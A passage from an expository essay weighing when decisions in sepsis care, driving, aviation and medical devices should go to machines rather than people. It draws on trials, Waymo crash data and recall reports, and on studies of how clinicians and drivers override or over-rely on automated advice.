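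The Harvard-led study also tested decisions about managing patients, but only on written cases. Neither of the comparisons above involved choosing a treatment, which the woman with sepsis needs. The closest research to her case is *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care* (2018), by Komorowski and colleagues. They used the records of thousands of intensive-care patients to train a program to choose doses of fluid and vasopressor. On average, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had given. In a separate set of hospitals, death rates were lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give the doses the program would have recommended.

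That sounds like the record imagined for the sepsis program, and it has a serious weakness because no patient received a treatment on the program's advice. Doctors give unusual doses to patients who worry them, often for reasons not recorded in the database, and those patients die more often regardless of treatment. The researchers adjusted for the differences they could see, but if an unrecorded sign of danger led doctors to depart from the program's doses, agreement with the program would be associated with survival even if its advice were worthless. Only a trial that randomly assigns patients to the program removes this problem.

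Randomized trials have tested the artificial pancreas, which measures a diabetic person's blood sugar and adjusts an insulin pump every few minutes without a human approving each change. Brown and colleagues (2019), in *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, assigned 168 people to this system or to a pump and sensor that they managed themselves. The share of time that blood sugar stayed in the target range rose from 61% to 71% with the system and stayed at 59% in the other group. This is strong evidence for delegating the decision, but the trial compared the machine with patients managing their own illness. Showing that it outperforms diabetes specialists would require a different trial.

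### Better overall, worse on ice

A driverless car could have the same problem with icy roads that the sepsis program had with the rare complication. Suppose the car crashes once per million miles on dry roads and ten times per million on icy ones, while people crash four times per million on dry roads and six times per million on icy ones.

| | Dry roads | Icy roads | Overall, 2% of miles icy | Overall, 50% of miles icy |
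|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4 | 6 | 4.04 | 5.0 |
| Machine | 1 | 10 | 1.18 | 5.5 |

In a city where 2% of the miles are icy, the car has 71% fewer crashes than people, and people can tell from the temperature when it is likely to do worse. Leaving the icy miles to people would lower the overall crash rate from 1.18 to 1.10. In a place where half the miles are icy, the same car has more crashes overall than people do.

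The testers may not be able to detect the problem. After 50 million miles in the first city, the car has driven a million on ice and had about ten crashes there, where people would have had six. Ten crashes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 5 to 18 per million miles, so the testers could not say with confidence that the car is worse on ice. By then its overall superiority would be beyond doubt. The IIHS cyclist result is inconclusive for the same reason, with three crashes where people would have had about two and a half.

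Testers who look at enough small groups will also find some in which the machine seems worse by chance. It makes sense to name the suspect groups before looking at the data and to collect extra cases from them. Icy roads are an obvious candidate. Waymo points out that the cities in its comparison have no appreciable snowfall, so the comparison doesn't show how its cars or human drivers perform in snow.

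### Whom the machine replaces

"The average expert" is a statistical construction, but a program that takes over a decision replaces the particular person who would otherwise have made it. Suppose doctors choose correctly for 70% of septic patients overall. A leading specialist treats 20% of the patients and is right for 94% of them, ordinary doctors treat 50% and are right for 70%, and exhausted doctors at the end of a night shift treat 30% and are right for 54%. The program is right for 90% of patients, whichever doctor it replaces.

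Using the program for every patient raises the hospital's success rate from 70% to 90%. Leaving the specialist's patients to the specialist raises it slightly more, to 90.8%. Using the program only for the exhausted doctors' patients raises it to 80.8%, which is more than half the benefit from less than a third of the patients. A hospital that wants to start cautiously should probably start with those patients.

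Tired and drunk driving makes up a large part of the human benchmark for driving. Teoh and colleagues point out that the benchmark includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers, so it measures how people actually drive rather than how well they could. They consider it legitimate to compare machines with either standard, but the second comparison is harder because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. Waymo assesses its software's responses against a model of an unimpaired driver with eyes on the hazard, but it cannot turn this into a crash rate without knowing those miles. It also lacks public data on taxi drivers, the people its service most directly replaces.

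*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles found 92% fewer bodily-injury insurance claims than for the general driving population, and 90% fewer than for people in recent cars with modern safety equipment. Newer cars therefore explain very little of the advantage. But that second group could still include drunk drivers. A careful driver whose crash rate is a third of the average would do about as well as Waymo on the IIHS figures.

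### One mistake everywhere

Copies of a program are more likely than doctors to all make the same mistake. Suppose that a thousand hospitals each treat one patient with a rare drug interaction. If each doctor independently has a 10% chance of missing it, about 100 patients will be harmed, and usually between 80 and 120. Now suppose that the hospitals all use the same program instead, and there is a 10% chance that it cannot recognise the interaction. The average harm is still 100 patients, but there is a 90% chance that nobody is harmed and a 10% chance that all thousand patients are.

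Something like this happened with Waymo's cars and school buses. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing. Waymo's software already had a feature to keep its cars from blocking buses, and a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how it predicted the movements of other road users. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, the combination meant that a car that had stopped for a school bus could register itself as blocking the bus and drive on while the lights were still flashing. All 3,067 cars with the software had the defect. A few drivers in a human fleet might also pass stopped school buses, but the whole fleet would not start doing so in the same month.

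No car hit anyone as a result, so the defect does not appear in the injury figures above. The company noticed it because passes became more frequent, and engineers found the cause in October, within weeks of the first known case. A shared error is easier to notice because it forms a pattern, and one correction can reach every car. The update took twelve days to reach 3,067 cars, faster than anyone could retrain that many human drivers.

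But the correction may not have worked. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses, and that the Austin school district had counted five more incidents in November after the update. Federal investigators at the NTSB are examining further cases from January. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents had occurred after the company said the fix was complete.

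Shared error also weakens the statistics. The rule of three assumes that every mile carries the same risk, but Waymo pools miles driven under many versions of its software. A clean record for last year's version is only indirect evidence about this year's. Waymo correctly argues that splitting the miles would leave too few in each group, and it relies on separate tests before each release to show that the new version is safe.

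### From tests to use

Waymo's figures come from ordinary service, so they are fairly direct evidence of how its cars perform in those cities. A hospital that buys a program because it did well on a test has to assume more about how it will perform in use. In the test, someone else has already collected the facts and typed them up, and each case has a known answer. On the ward, blood results can be late, fluid charts can be wrong, and the program's advice changes what the nurses measure next.

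A hospital that relies on the examination assumes that the program will perform as well on the ward as it did in the test. The hospital can check this by first running the program on live patients' data, in the exact form it plans to use, without anyone acting on the output.

### How much better is enough

The best-known case for accepting a small margin is *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Kalra and Groves, also at RAND. They compared releasing driverless cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives over time in almost all the futures they modelled, because people keep dying in ordinary crashes during the wait. Waymo makes the same argument against waiting until the technology is perfect.

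In a simplified example, a country has 100 road deaths a year. A machine that is 10% safer could replace every driver now, and one that is 90% safer will be ready in ten years. Releasing the first machine saves 10 lives a year, or 100 by the time the second arrives. But if the early machine's fatal crashes cause a public backlash that delays the better one by two years, 80 more people die in each year of delay, and the country ends up 60 lives worse off. Any delay longer than fifteen months outweighs the benefit of starting early.

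The case for early release therefore depends a good deal on how people react to the machine's failures, and some evidence suggests they react strongly. Teoh and colleagues observe that two notorious crashes were enough to damage public confidence and shut down whole programmes. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. But cars on the road gather experience that test tracks can't supply, so waiting could delay the better machine as well.

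Another objection is that a machine can be safer than the average driver and still put most people in more danger. Suppose that of 100 drivers, 90 have one crash each over some period and the other ten have ten each. The average is 1.9. A machine that is 10% safer than average would have 1.71, which is more than 90 of the 100 drivers have. If it replaced them all, total crashes would fall from 190 to 171, but those 90 would be in more danger than before. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) found that people demand very safe driverless cars partly because they believe they drive better than average themselves. Many of them are overconfident, but in a population like this one, 90% of drivers would be right to believe it.

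This objection is strong against making everyone switch when the machine is only 10% better than the average driver. It is much weaker at Waymo's present figures, because few drivers would be safer driving themselves. The required margin should probably also depend on who would otherwise be driving. A small advantage over the average would justify replacing a drunk driver but not a careful one.

Some people in the field think the demands on machines are already too high. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human*, the head of the association of US state highway safety offices complains that the public expects driverless cars to be flawless but accepts the deaths that human drivers cause. Teoh and colleagues are more reserved, holding that a lower crash rate than people's does not by itself make a system "safe". Waymo agrees to the extent that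 it uses a separate process, with its own criteria for unreasonable risk, to decide whether a release is safe enough.

A comparison with people cannot settle every case. A human driver who passes a stopped school bus can be fined even if he does it less often than average. Waymo claimed that its cars did better than human drivers around school buses, which may well have been true, since human drivers pass stopped buses too. The Austin school district still asked the company to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure that they would obey the law.

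## How much time a human needs to improve a decision

Human review can be useful even when the machine has a better average record. For example, an attentive person in the driving seat could have kept some of Waymo's cars from passing school buses. But a reviewer needs time to notice that a decision needs review, understand the situation, judge the machine's choice and act. If this takes longer than the time available for the decision, the reviewer acts too late or skips a step.

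### The driver's nine-tenths of a second

Psychologists measure *takeover time*, which is how long a person in a self-driving car needs to resume control after an alert or a sudden hazard. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 520 average times from 129 studies, nearly all in simulators. In the most urgent situations, the mean was 2.25 seconds. A car doing 50 kilometres an hour covers about 31 metres in that time, so if it waited for an average driver's decision, it would hit the van 25 metres away before he touched the controls.

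Drivers holding a phone or another device took 3.61 seconds on average to take over. Part of the delay is physical, since moving the arms back to the wheel can take longer than perceiving and understanding the alert. Drivers were about a second faster the second time they took over. Most of the experiments tested the same people repeatedly, so the averages probably understate how long a driver needs in a first emergency.

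Even the fastest recorded responses are too slow to leave time for judgment. In one experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, people who only had to brake when a red stop sign appeared took 0.87 seconds. Takeovers have been faster in real cars than in simulators. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, which is still more time than the driver behind the van has.

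These figures measure how soon a driver responds, not whether the response is good. Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles to find out how much time drivers need to take over safely and comfortably. Experimenters often allow seven seconds, which may be too short for many drivers. The reviewers found that the time various studies recommended allowing exceeded the average takeover time by about 6 seconds. Adding the 2.65 seconds for the takeover itself gives a total of about 9 seconds, almost ten times what the driver has. This estimate is rough because the studies used different speeds and standards of success, and a minority of drivers need much longer than the average.

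Pilots usually get more warning of a collision than drivers do. Inagaki (2005) notes in *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety* that an airliner's collision-avoidance system tells the crew to climb or descend 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, and that trained pilots are expected to respond within five seconds. A car's collision warning may come only a few seconds before the crash, and whoever is driving has to respond.

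### The doctor's hour

The doctor has time for all four steps. Suppose she needs five minutes to see the program's recommendation and reach the bed, ten to examine the patient and read the chart, ten to decide, and ten to set up the drug, for a total of 35 minutes. She could even collect new evidence with a test that takes a few minutes. Raising the patient's legs shifts roughly 300 millilitres of blood towards the heart, and if the heart then pumps noticeably more, extra fluid will probably help.

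Waiting may harm the patient, though it is hard to say how much. *Time to Treatment and Mortality during Mandated Emergency Care for Sepsis* (Seymour et al., 2017) studied 49,331 patients with sepsis at 149 hospitals in New York State. Each extra hour before antibiotics was associated with 4% higher odds of dying in hospital. About 23% of the patients died, so this is roughly 0.7 percentage points per hour. The study was observational, so the true effect could be smaller if hospitals that give antibiotics late are also worse in other ways, or larger if doctors treat the sickest patients first.

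*Prehospital antibiotics in the ambulance for sepsis* (Alam and colleagues, 2018), a randomized trial, found no such harm from the delay. Dutch ambulance crews gave one group of patients antibiotics about an hour and a half earlier than the group receiving usual care, and 8% of each group died within 28 days. Few of these patients were in shock, so the result may not apply to a woman whose blood pressure is already falling.

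Neither study concerns the choice between fluid and a vasopressor. The closest trial is *Early Restrictive or Liberal Fluid Management for Sepsis-Induced Hypotension* (2023), which randomly assigned 1,563 patients to less fluid with earlier vasopressors or to more fluid. By day 90, 14.0% of the first group and 14.9% of the second had died before going home, a difference that chance could easily produce. A program would therefore achieve little by prescribing one of these treatments for everybody, and could save lives only by identifying which patients do better with each.

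The evidence that delay does harm is stronger for stroke. Most strokes happen when a clot blocks an artery in the brain, and the drug alteplase can dissolve the clot. *Effect of treatment delay, age, and stroke severity on the effects of intravenous thrombolysis with alteplase for acute ischaemic stroke* (Emberson et al., 2014) pooled nine randomized trials with 6,756 patients. Among patients treated within three hours, 33% recovered with little or no disability, compared with 23% of those who did not get the drug. This gain of ten percentage points fell to five for patients treated between 3 and 4.5 hours, and to two for those treated later. The trials randomly assigned the drug, not the delay, so the comparison between early and late patients is partly observational. But each group was compared with its own untreated patients, which makes this evidence much more convincing than the sepsis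 figure.

### When review is worth the wait

Review can correct a machine's mistakes, but it can also overturn correct decisions, and it takes time. A simple test, devised here and not taken from the literature, compares these effects. Let

- *e* be the machine's error rate,
- *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and corrects,
- *f* the share of its correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns,
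- *L* the average loss from a wrong decision, and
- *D* the average loss from the delay.

Without review, the expected loss per decision is *e·L*. With review, it is (1 − *c*)·*e·L* from the errors that remain, plus (1 − *e*)·*f·L* from the good decisions that the reviewer spoils, plus *D*. Review therefore pays only if

*e·c·L* > (1 − *e*)·*f·L* + *D*

Suppose the program is wrong about 10% of patients (*e* = 0.10), and the doctor catches half of its errors (*c* = 0.5) and wrongly overturns 5% of its correct decisions (*f* = 0.05). For every 1,000 patients, she corrects 50 wrong decisions and overturns 45 correct ones. That is a net gain of five correct decisions, so review is worthwhile only if the loss from the delay is less than 0.5% of *L*.

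If the wrong treatment raises a patient's risk of death by ten percentage points, the delay can add at most 0.05 points for the review to be worthwhile. At the New York rate of 0.7 points an hour, a delay of about four minutes adds that much risk. That rate is for antibiotics and is only a stand-in for the harm of delaying a vasopressor, which nobody has measured in this way, but it shows how little delay a mediocre review can justify.

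With less time, *c* tends to fall, because the reviewer cannot look for what the machine missed. At first *f* tends to rise, because he relies more on first impressions. The figures in this table are invented to show the pattern:

| Time for review | *c* | *f* | Corrected per 1,000 | Spoiled per 1,000 | Review pays if delay costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.8 | 0.01 | 80 | 9 | 7.1% of *L* |
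| One hour | 0.5 | 0.05 | 50 | 45 | 0.5% of *L* |
| Ten minutes | 0.3 | 0.08 | 30 | 72 | never pays |
| One second | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | never pays |

A day would allow an excellent review, but on the same assumptions the patient could safely wait only about an hour. In the last row the reviewer has no time to act, so he neither helps nor harms. A driver who reacts by reflex would make things worse, and Zhang and colleagues report that several experiments with short warnings produced fast but hazardous braking and steering.

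More time doesn't guarantee a high *c*, because the reviewer may not be looking. In an experiment Inagaki describes, twenty students drove with a cruise control that alerted them whenever the car in front braked too hard for the system to handle. After seven trials with correct alerts, the alert failed to sound, and the students reacted significantly later than before.

New evidence can improve a decision more than extra thinking time. Suppose the leg-raising test takes five minutes and lets the doctor catch 60% of the program's errors while overturning only 2% of its correct decisions. She then corrects 60 decisions per 1,000 and spoils 18, which could justify a delay of about 36 minutes. Brain scans for stroke are a well-established check of this kind. More than one stroke in ten comes from bleeding, which alteplase could make fatal, so doctors scan the brain before giving the drug even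 though treatment is urgent. The scan catches nearly all the bleeds and rarely leads doctors to withhold the drug by mistake.

The test is demanding even when delay does no harm. With *e* = 0.10, *c* has to be more than nine times *f*. The doctor who is right seven times in ten, and who overrides the program whenever she disagrees, has a *c* of 0.7 and an *f* of 0.3, so she fails the test. (Her *c* of 0.7 is also the reason for the 97% ceiling in the earlier example.) If the program is wrong 1% of the time, *c* has to be more than 99 times *f*. As machines improve, reviewers who override them have to become much more selective to be of any use.

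### Warning the driver or braking for him

A car that detects danger can warn the driver or brake by itself. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, used a probability model to compare the two. The computer first judges whether the traffic situation is dangerous, for example because the car in front has braked hard. If so, it checks whether the driver is already braking, and steps in only if he isn't. It can be wrong about the danger or about whether the driver is braking.

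Let *d* be the probability that it recognises a real danger, *r* the probability that it correctly sees that the driver is doing nothing, and *w* the probability that he responds properly to a warning. If its two judgments fail independently, then in a dangerous moment with an inactive driver:

- probability that a warning prevents the accident = *d·r·w*
- probability that automatic braking prevents it = *d·r*

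Suppose *d* = 0.95, *r* = 0.98 and *w* = 0.6. Automatic braking prevents the accident with probability 0.95 × 0.98 = 0.93, and a warning prevents it with probability 0.93 × 0.6 = 0.56. Braking can never do worse on this measure, because a warning depends on everything that braking depends on and also on the driver's response. For the driver behind the van, *w* would be close to zero.

But the computer can also misclassify a safe moment as dangerous, with probability *a*. The probability of a false intervention when the driver is rightly doing nothing is then *a·r*. This probability is the same for both designs, but a false warning is a nuisance, while braking hard for no reason can cause a rear-end collision.

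Safe moments are far more common than dangerous ones, so even a tiny *a* can matter a lot. Suppose that ten of a million moments in which the driver is not braking are dangerous, and that the computer misjudges one safe moment in 10,000. Automatic braking then prevents 9.3 accidents and causes about 98 needless stops, while warnings prevent 5.6 accidents and cause about 98 needless alarms. Braking prevents 3.7 more accidents, so if we ignore the annoyance of the alarms, it is better only if a needless stop does less than about one twenty-sixth of the harm of an accident. If the computer misjudges only one safe moment in a million, there is about one needless stop, and braking is clearly better.

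The computer can reduce *a* by waiting to collect more information. Inagaki and Sheridan point out that waiting makes warnings less useful, because the driver has less time to respond. Automatic braking can wait longer because it doesn't have to leave time for a human to respond. Giving the machine authority to act can therefore make its decisions more accurate as well as faster.

### Blocking what the driver wants to do

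The driver behind the van would have swerved into the path of a motorcyclist. Inagaki and Sheridan analysed a similar case, in which a driver is about to change lanes without noticing a faster vehicle approaching from behind. Here the machine must prevent an action rather than supply a missing one. Under *hard protection*, it ignores the driver's steering for a while, and he cannot override it. Under *soft protection*, the wheel becomes stiffer, but he can still turn it with more force.

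Hard protection prevents the accident whenever the computer correctly detects both the intended lane change and the danger. Soft protection prevents it only if the driver also gives up the lane change when he feels the resistance. When the computer is wrong and the lane is clear, soft protection lets him go ahead, while hard protection makes him miss a safe lane change. Such mistakes are more likely than in the braking case because a car can easily detect whether its brake pedal is down, but it has to infer an intended lane change from signs such as repeated glances at the side mirror.

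In *Support by Warning or by Action*, Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai tested warnings and automatic action in a driving simulator. Both reduced accidents compared with no support, but warnings were less effective because drivers sometimes disregarded them. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection against changing lanes, even though it prevented more accidents than warnings did. The computer never made a mistake in these experiments, so false interventions during the test cannot explain the difference. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does what they failed to do, but resent one that stops them from doing what they want.

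They propose soft protection as a compromise, and it may well work for an ordinary lane change, but it gives the driver little real control in an emergency. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour*, considers it unrealistic to expect a driver to watch an emergency braking system, decide that it is performing badly and intervene, all within a few seconds. The driver behind the van might push through a stiff wheel by reflex, and soft protection would fail to protect the motorcyclist.

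### The take-off decision in four phases

Whether a human or a machine should decide can change within seconds. Inagaki's 2000 analysis of aborted take-offs compares the expected losses from three kinds of mistake: taking off when the aircraft should have stopped, stopping when nothing was wrong, and braking too late and running off the end of the runway. A pilot who hesitates over an engine alert can either trust it and treat the engine as failed, or distrust it and treat the engine as working.

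As Inagaki sets out the result, it depends on how close the aircraft is to V1, the speed above which it should take off anyway:

| When the engine alert sounds | Who should decide |
|---|---|
| Far below V1 | The pilot |
| Near V1, when a pilot can stop in time only by not hesitating | Depends on the situation |
| Closer to V1, when only the computer can stop in time | Depends on the situation |
| So close to V1 that neither can stop in time | The computer |

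In every phase, a pilot who hesitates does at least as well by distrusting the alert as by trusting it. In the first phase, the pilot should decide even though he may be slow or mistaken, probably because he can recognise some false alerts that an automatic system would obey. In the last phase, recognising false alerts does not help, because the aircraft should take off whether or not the engine has failed.

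The wording of the alert causes part of the trouble in the last phase. "Engine failure" means stop before V1 and go after it, and the pilot has to work out which applies. In the model, a display that says "Go" makes the pilot as good as the computer in this phase. But in the experiments with Takae and Moray, some people still ran off the runway when they had full authority, while nobody did when the computer could take over.

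### Emergency braking on real roads

Millions of drivers have already delegated one decision to automatic emergency braking, which slows or stops a car when a collision is imminent and the driver has not braked hard enough. The system only has to do better than someone who is failing to brake hard enough at that moment, so it doesn't have to be an expert or drive better than a person.

PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and NHTSA, combined equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police crash reports from 16 American states in *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025). Cars with emergency braking ran into the back of other vehicles 49% less often than cars without it. The reduction was 46% for the oldest models in the study and 52% for the newest. A second analysis of the data, *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance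 Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), found a 55% reduction in such crashes that involved at least moderate injuries.

Both studies are observational, and the researchers knew only whether a car had left the factory with the system, not whether it was switched on. Every car with emergency braking also had a collision warning, so the 49% is the combined effect of warning and braking. The results for lane departure better separate the effect of warnings from that of automatic action. Warnings alone did not significantly reduce the number of cars running off the road, while warnings with automatic steering assistance reduced it by 5.3%. The model predicts that automatic action will help more than warnings alone, and these results fit that, though the benefit is small.

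Emergency braking also halves rear-end crashes, but cars with pedestrian detection hit pedestrians and cyclists only about 9% less often. The evidence therefore supports giving the system authority to brake for vehicles ahead, but is much weaker for the people most vulnerable in a crash.

Regulators long worried that drivers would stop paying attention if the car could save them. In Japan, according to Inagaki, this concern led to systems that reduced the damage from a collision instead of trying to prevent it. He doubts that drivers would rely on emergency braking, because it works for only a few seconds and gives them no useful free time. Cruise control is more tempting to rely on because it can free a driver's attention for much of a journey.

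The United States is now debating how good automatic emergency braking systems have to be. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 manufacturers have kept a voluntary promise to fit them to nearly all vehicles weighing up to 10,000 pounds. A stricter federal rule would require the systems to brake for vehicles ahead at up to 90 miles an hour and for pedestrians at up to 45. In November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the rule's deadline from 2029 to 2031. Perez's *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (2026) reports that the agency's head said the technology had not progressed as much as expected, while a safety group called the delay unnecessary and dangerous.

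### Medical devices that act alone

An implanted defibrillator monitors the heart and, without human approval, delivers a shock when it detects a rhythm that could kill. Such a rhythm can make the patient unconscious within seconds, and the American Heart Association estimates that without chest compressions the chance of survival falls by 7 to 10% with each minute before a shock. Neither a doctor nor the patient could review the decision in time.

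*Prophylactic Implantation of a Defibrillator in Patients with Myocardial Infarction and Reduced Ejection Fraction* (Moss et al., 2002) reports a randomized trial that assigned 1,232 people with hearts damaged by a heart attack to a defibrillator or to ordinary treatment. Over an average of 20 months, 14.2% of those with the device died, compared with 19.8% of the others.

Defibrillators also intervene when they shouldn't, and a needless shock is painful and possibly dangerous. In *Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality through ICD Programming*, Moss and colleagues (2012) tested different settings on 1,500 patients. One group's devices ignored heart rates below 200 beats a minute. Another group's waited longer before acting, up to a minute for the slower of the dangerous rhythms. Both settings cut the rate of first inappropriate treatments by more than three-quarters compared with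 the usual settings. Deaths also fell by more than half in the first group, while the smaller fall in the second could have been due to chance. The usual settings had acted too quickly, even though defibrillators are meant to act fast.

The artificial pancreas acts alone for a different reason: it makes too many decisions for a person to review. A person often has time to review a single dose, because injected insulin takes an hour or more to reach its full effect. But a system that adjusts the pump every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, about a third of them while its user is asleep. Most are so small that a single mistake does little harm, and the system can correct it after the next reading. The system that Brown and colleagues tested still leaves one important decision to the user, who has to tell it about meals. Blood sugar can rise faster after eating than the insulin can act,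 and only the user knows when a meal is about to start.

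## What happens when people keep the power to override

With the artificial pancreas, the user handles only meals. A more common compromise lets a person overrule the machine on any decision, in the hope that the machine will do better on average and the person will catch its mistakes. To test this, researchers have to measure how well people and the machine each do alone and how well they do together.

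### Better than the person, worse than the machine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. The paper expressed differences in standard deviations to put accuracy, error rates and quality scores on one scale. On average, the combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

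This average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. A hospital that lets doctors overrule a machine that outperforms them should therefore expect worse results than the machine would get alone, unless it has evidence to the contrary.

One set of experiments in the review produced both results with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's advice, so they would have done better by always following it. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust themselves. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the earlier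 arithmetic, in which people improve on a good program only if they override it very selectively.

A hospital that only compared its staff with and without the program could easily misread figures like those for the hotel reviews. It would see accuracy rise from 55% to 69%, but not that the program alone would have reached 73%. Most research also leaves out this comparison. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers, and only 171 of them included the AI working alone. In those 171, the combination fell 0.35 short of the better performer. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only small samples, so some figures may be wrong. But the pattern matches the one in the earlier set of papers, which hardly overlaps with this set.

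Dividing the work between people and AI may be better than having people second-guess the AI. In the 2026 analysis, human-AI combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though the studies that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

### Doctors with and without AI

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine without enough checking, either by following its advice or by missing what it does not flag. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, cites a randomised crossover study of 40 clinicians as evidence that an overseer who has been assigned and trained may still be unable to do the job. Each clinician looked for torn ligaments in 200 knee MRI scans, once with an AI's diagnosis and once without. The study counted an error as automation bias when a clinician was right without the AI but wrong after receiving wrong advice from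 it. These cases made up 132 of the 290 errors (45.5%) that clinicians made with the AI.

The percentage is alarming, but it is a share of a small number of cases. The AI corrected clinicians in 833 of the 8,000 readings and misled them in 132, and their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%. The AI alone was right in about 91% of readings, which was better than the average clinician but worse than clinicians using the AI. Per 1,000 readings, clinicians using the AI were right in 61 where it was wrong, and wrong in only 6 where it was right. By the test in the previous section, their review would be worthwhile unless the harm from the delay exceeded 5.5% of the loss from a wrong decision.

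Several conditions favoured the clinicians. They could check the advice against the scan, they saw how confident the AI was, and the researchers had shown them examples of its mistakes. Those interviewed afterwards denied that the AI had misled them, so asking staff whether they over-rely on a program is a poor way to find out.

A mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), had much worse results. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists, and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. An expert machine should make fewer errors than this, but even the very experienced radiologists did much worse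 when the suggestions were wrong.

Some doctors who agree with a machine's wrong diagnosis would have made the same mistake without seeing it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), doctors who saw a wrong diagnosis from the AI gave that diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). When the researchers ran the AI in the background and hid its output, doctors still gave its wrong diagnosis in 19 of 47 (40%), and chance could explain the difference.

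Doctors also reject good advice. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (2025) studied examiners assessing Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer. In 16% of cases, they disregarded a correct suggestion from the AI and made a wrong diagnosis.

Doctors who can override a machine can make two kinds of mistake, letting an unsafe dose through or stopping a safe one. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) found both in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a chart and a nurse played by a researcher. Each of 38 intensive-care doctors chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for six patients with sepsis, then saw a recommendation and said whether they would stop it if a machine were about to give it automatically. The researchers had made up the recommendations, and a third of them were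 dangerously high or low. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe doses and 29% of the safe ones.

If 10% of a real program's doses were unsafe, doctors who behaved like this would stop 83 unsafe doses and 261 safe ones per 1,000 patients. The review is worthwhile if stopping an unsafe dose prevents more than about three times the harm that stopping a safe one causes. This is very plausible, because the unsafe doses were extreme and a doctor who stops a safe dose can usually give another reasonable one. The doctors in the study were not under time pressure, though, and they knew that nobody had tested the system on live patients, which probably made them more suspicious.

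### What time pressure changes

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half the images in each round had a time limit. In about 7% of cases, wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct estimate. The time limit did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger, because hurried experts moved further towards the AI's figure. Overall, the AI improved the experts' performance and offset some of the damage from hurrying.

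*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025) likewise found that people under more time pressure did not accept significantly more of a facial-recognition system's errors. They were less accurate on the faces the system got wrong, and this was already true of their first answers, before they saw the system's answer. The test was weak because it included only two system errors at each level of pressure, but it suggests that time pressure mainly harms people's own judgment.

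That would still make overrides less useful. In *The PERFORM Study* (2025), a time limit cut trainee doctors' accuracy on written obstetrics and gynaecology cases from 73% to 50%, while the AI models' accuracy fell from 77% to 68%. The models' lead grew from about 4 percentage points to 18. That comparison involved no overrides, but Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-machine combinations did worst when the machine had a large lead.

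### Why reducing one failure can increase the other

Following wrong advice and rejecting right advice often depend on the same thing, which is how suspicious a person has to be before overriding. Suppose the sepsis program is right about 900 of 1,000 patients, and the doctor's doubts are a fairly good guide to its mistakes. These invented figures show what happens as she becomes readier to act on her doubts:

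| The doctor overrides | Wrong advice she follows | Right advice she rejects | Patients treated correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100 | 0 | 900 |
| Only on strong suspicion | 80 | 9 | 911 |
| On moderate suspicion | 56 | 45 | 899 |
| On slight suspicion | 26 | 180 | 794 |

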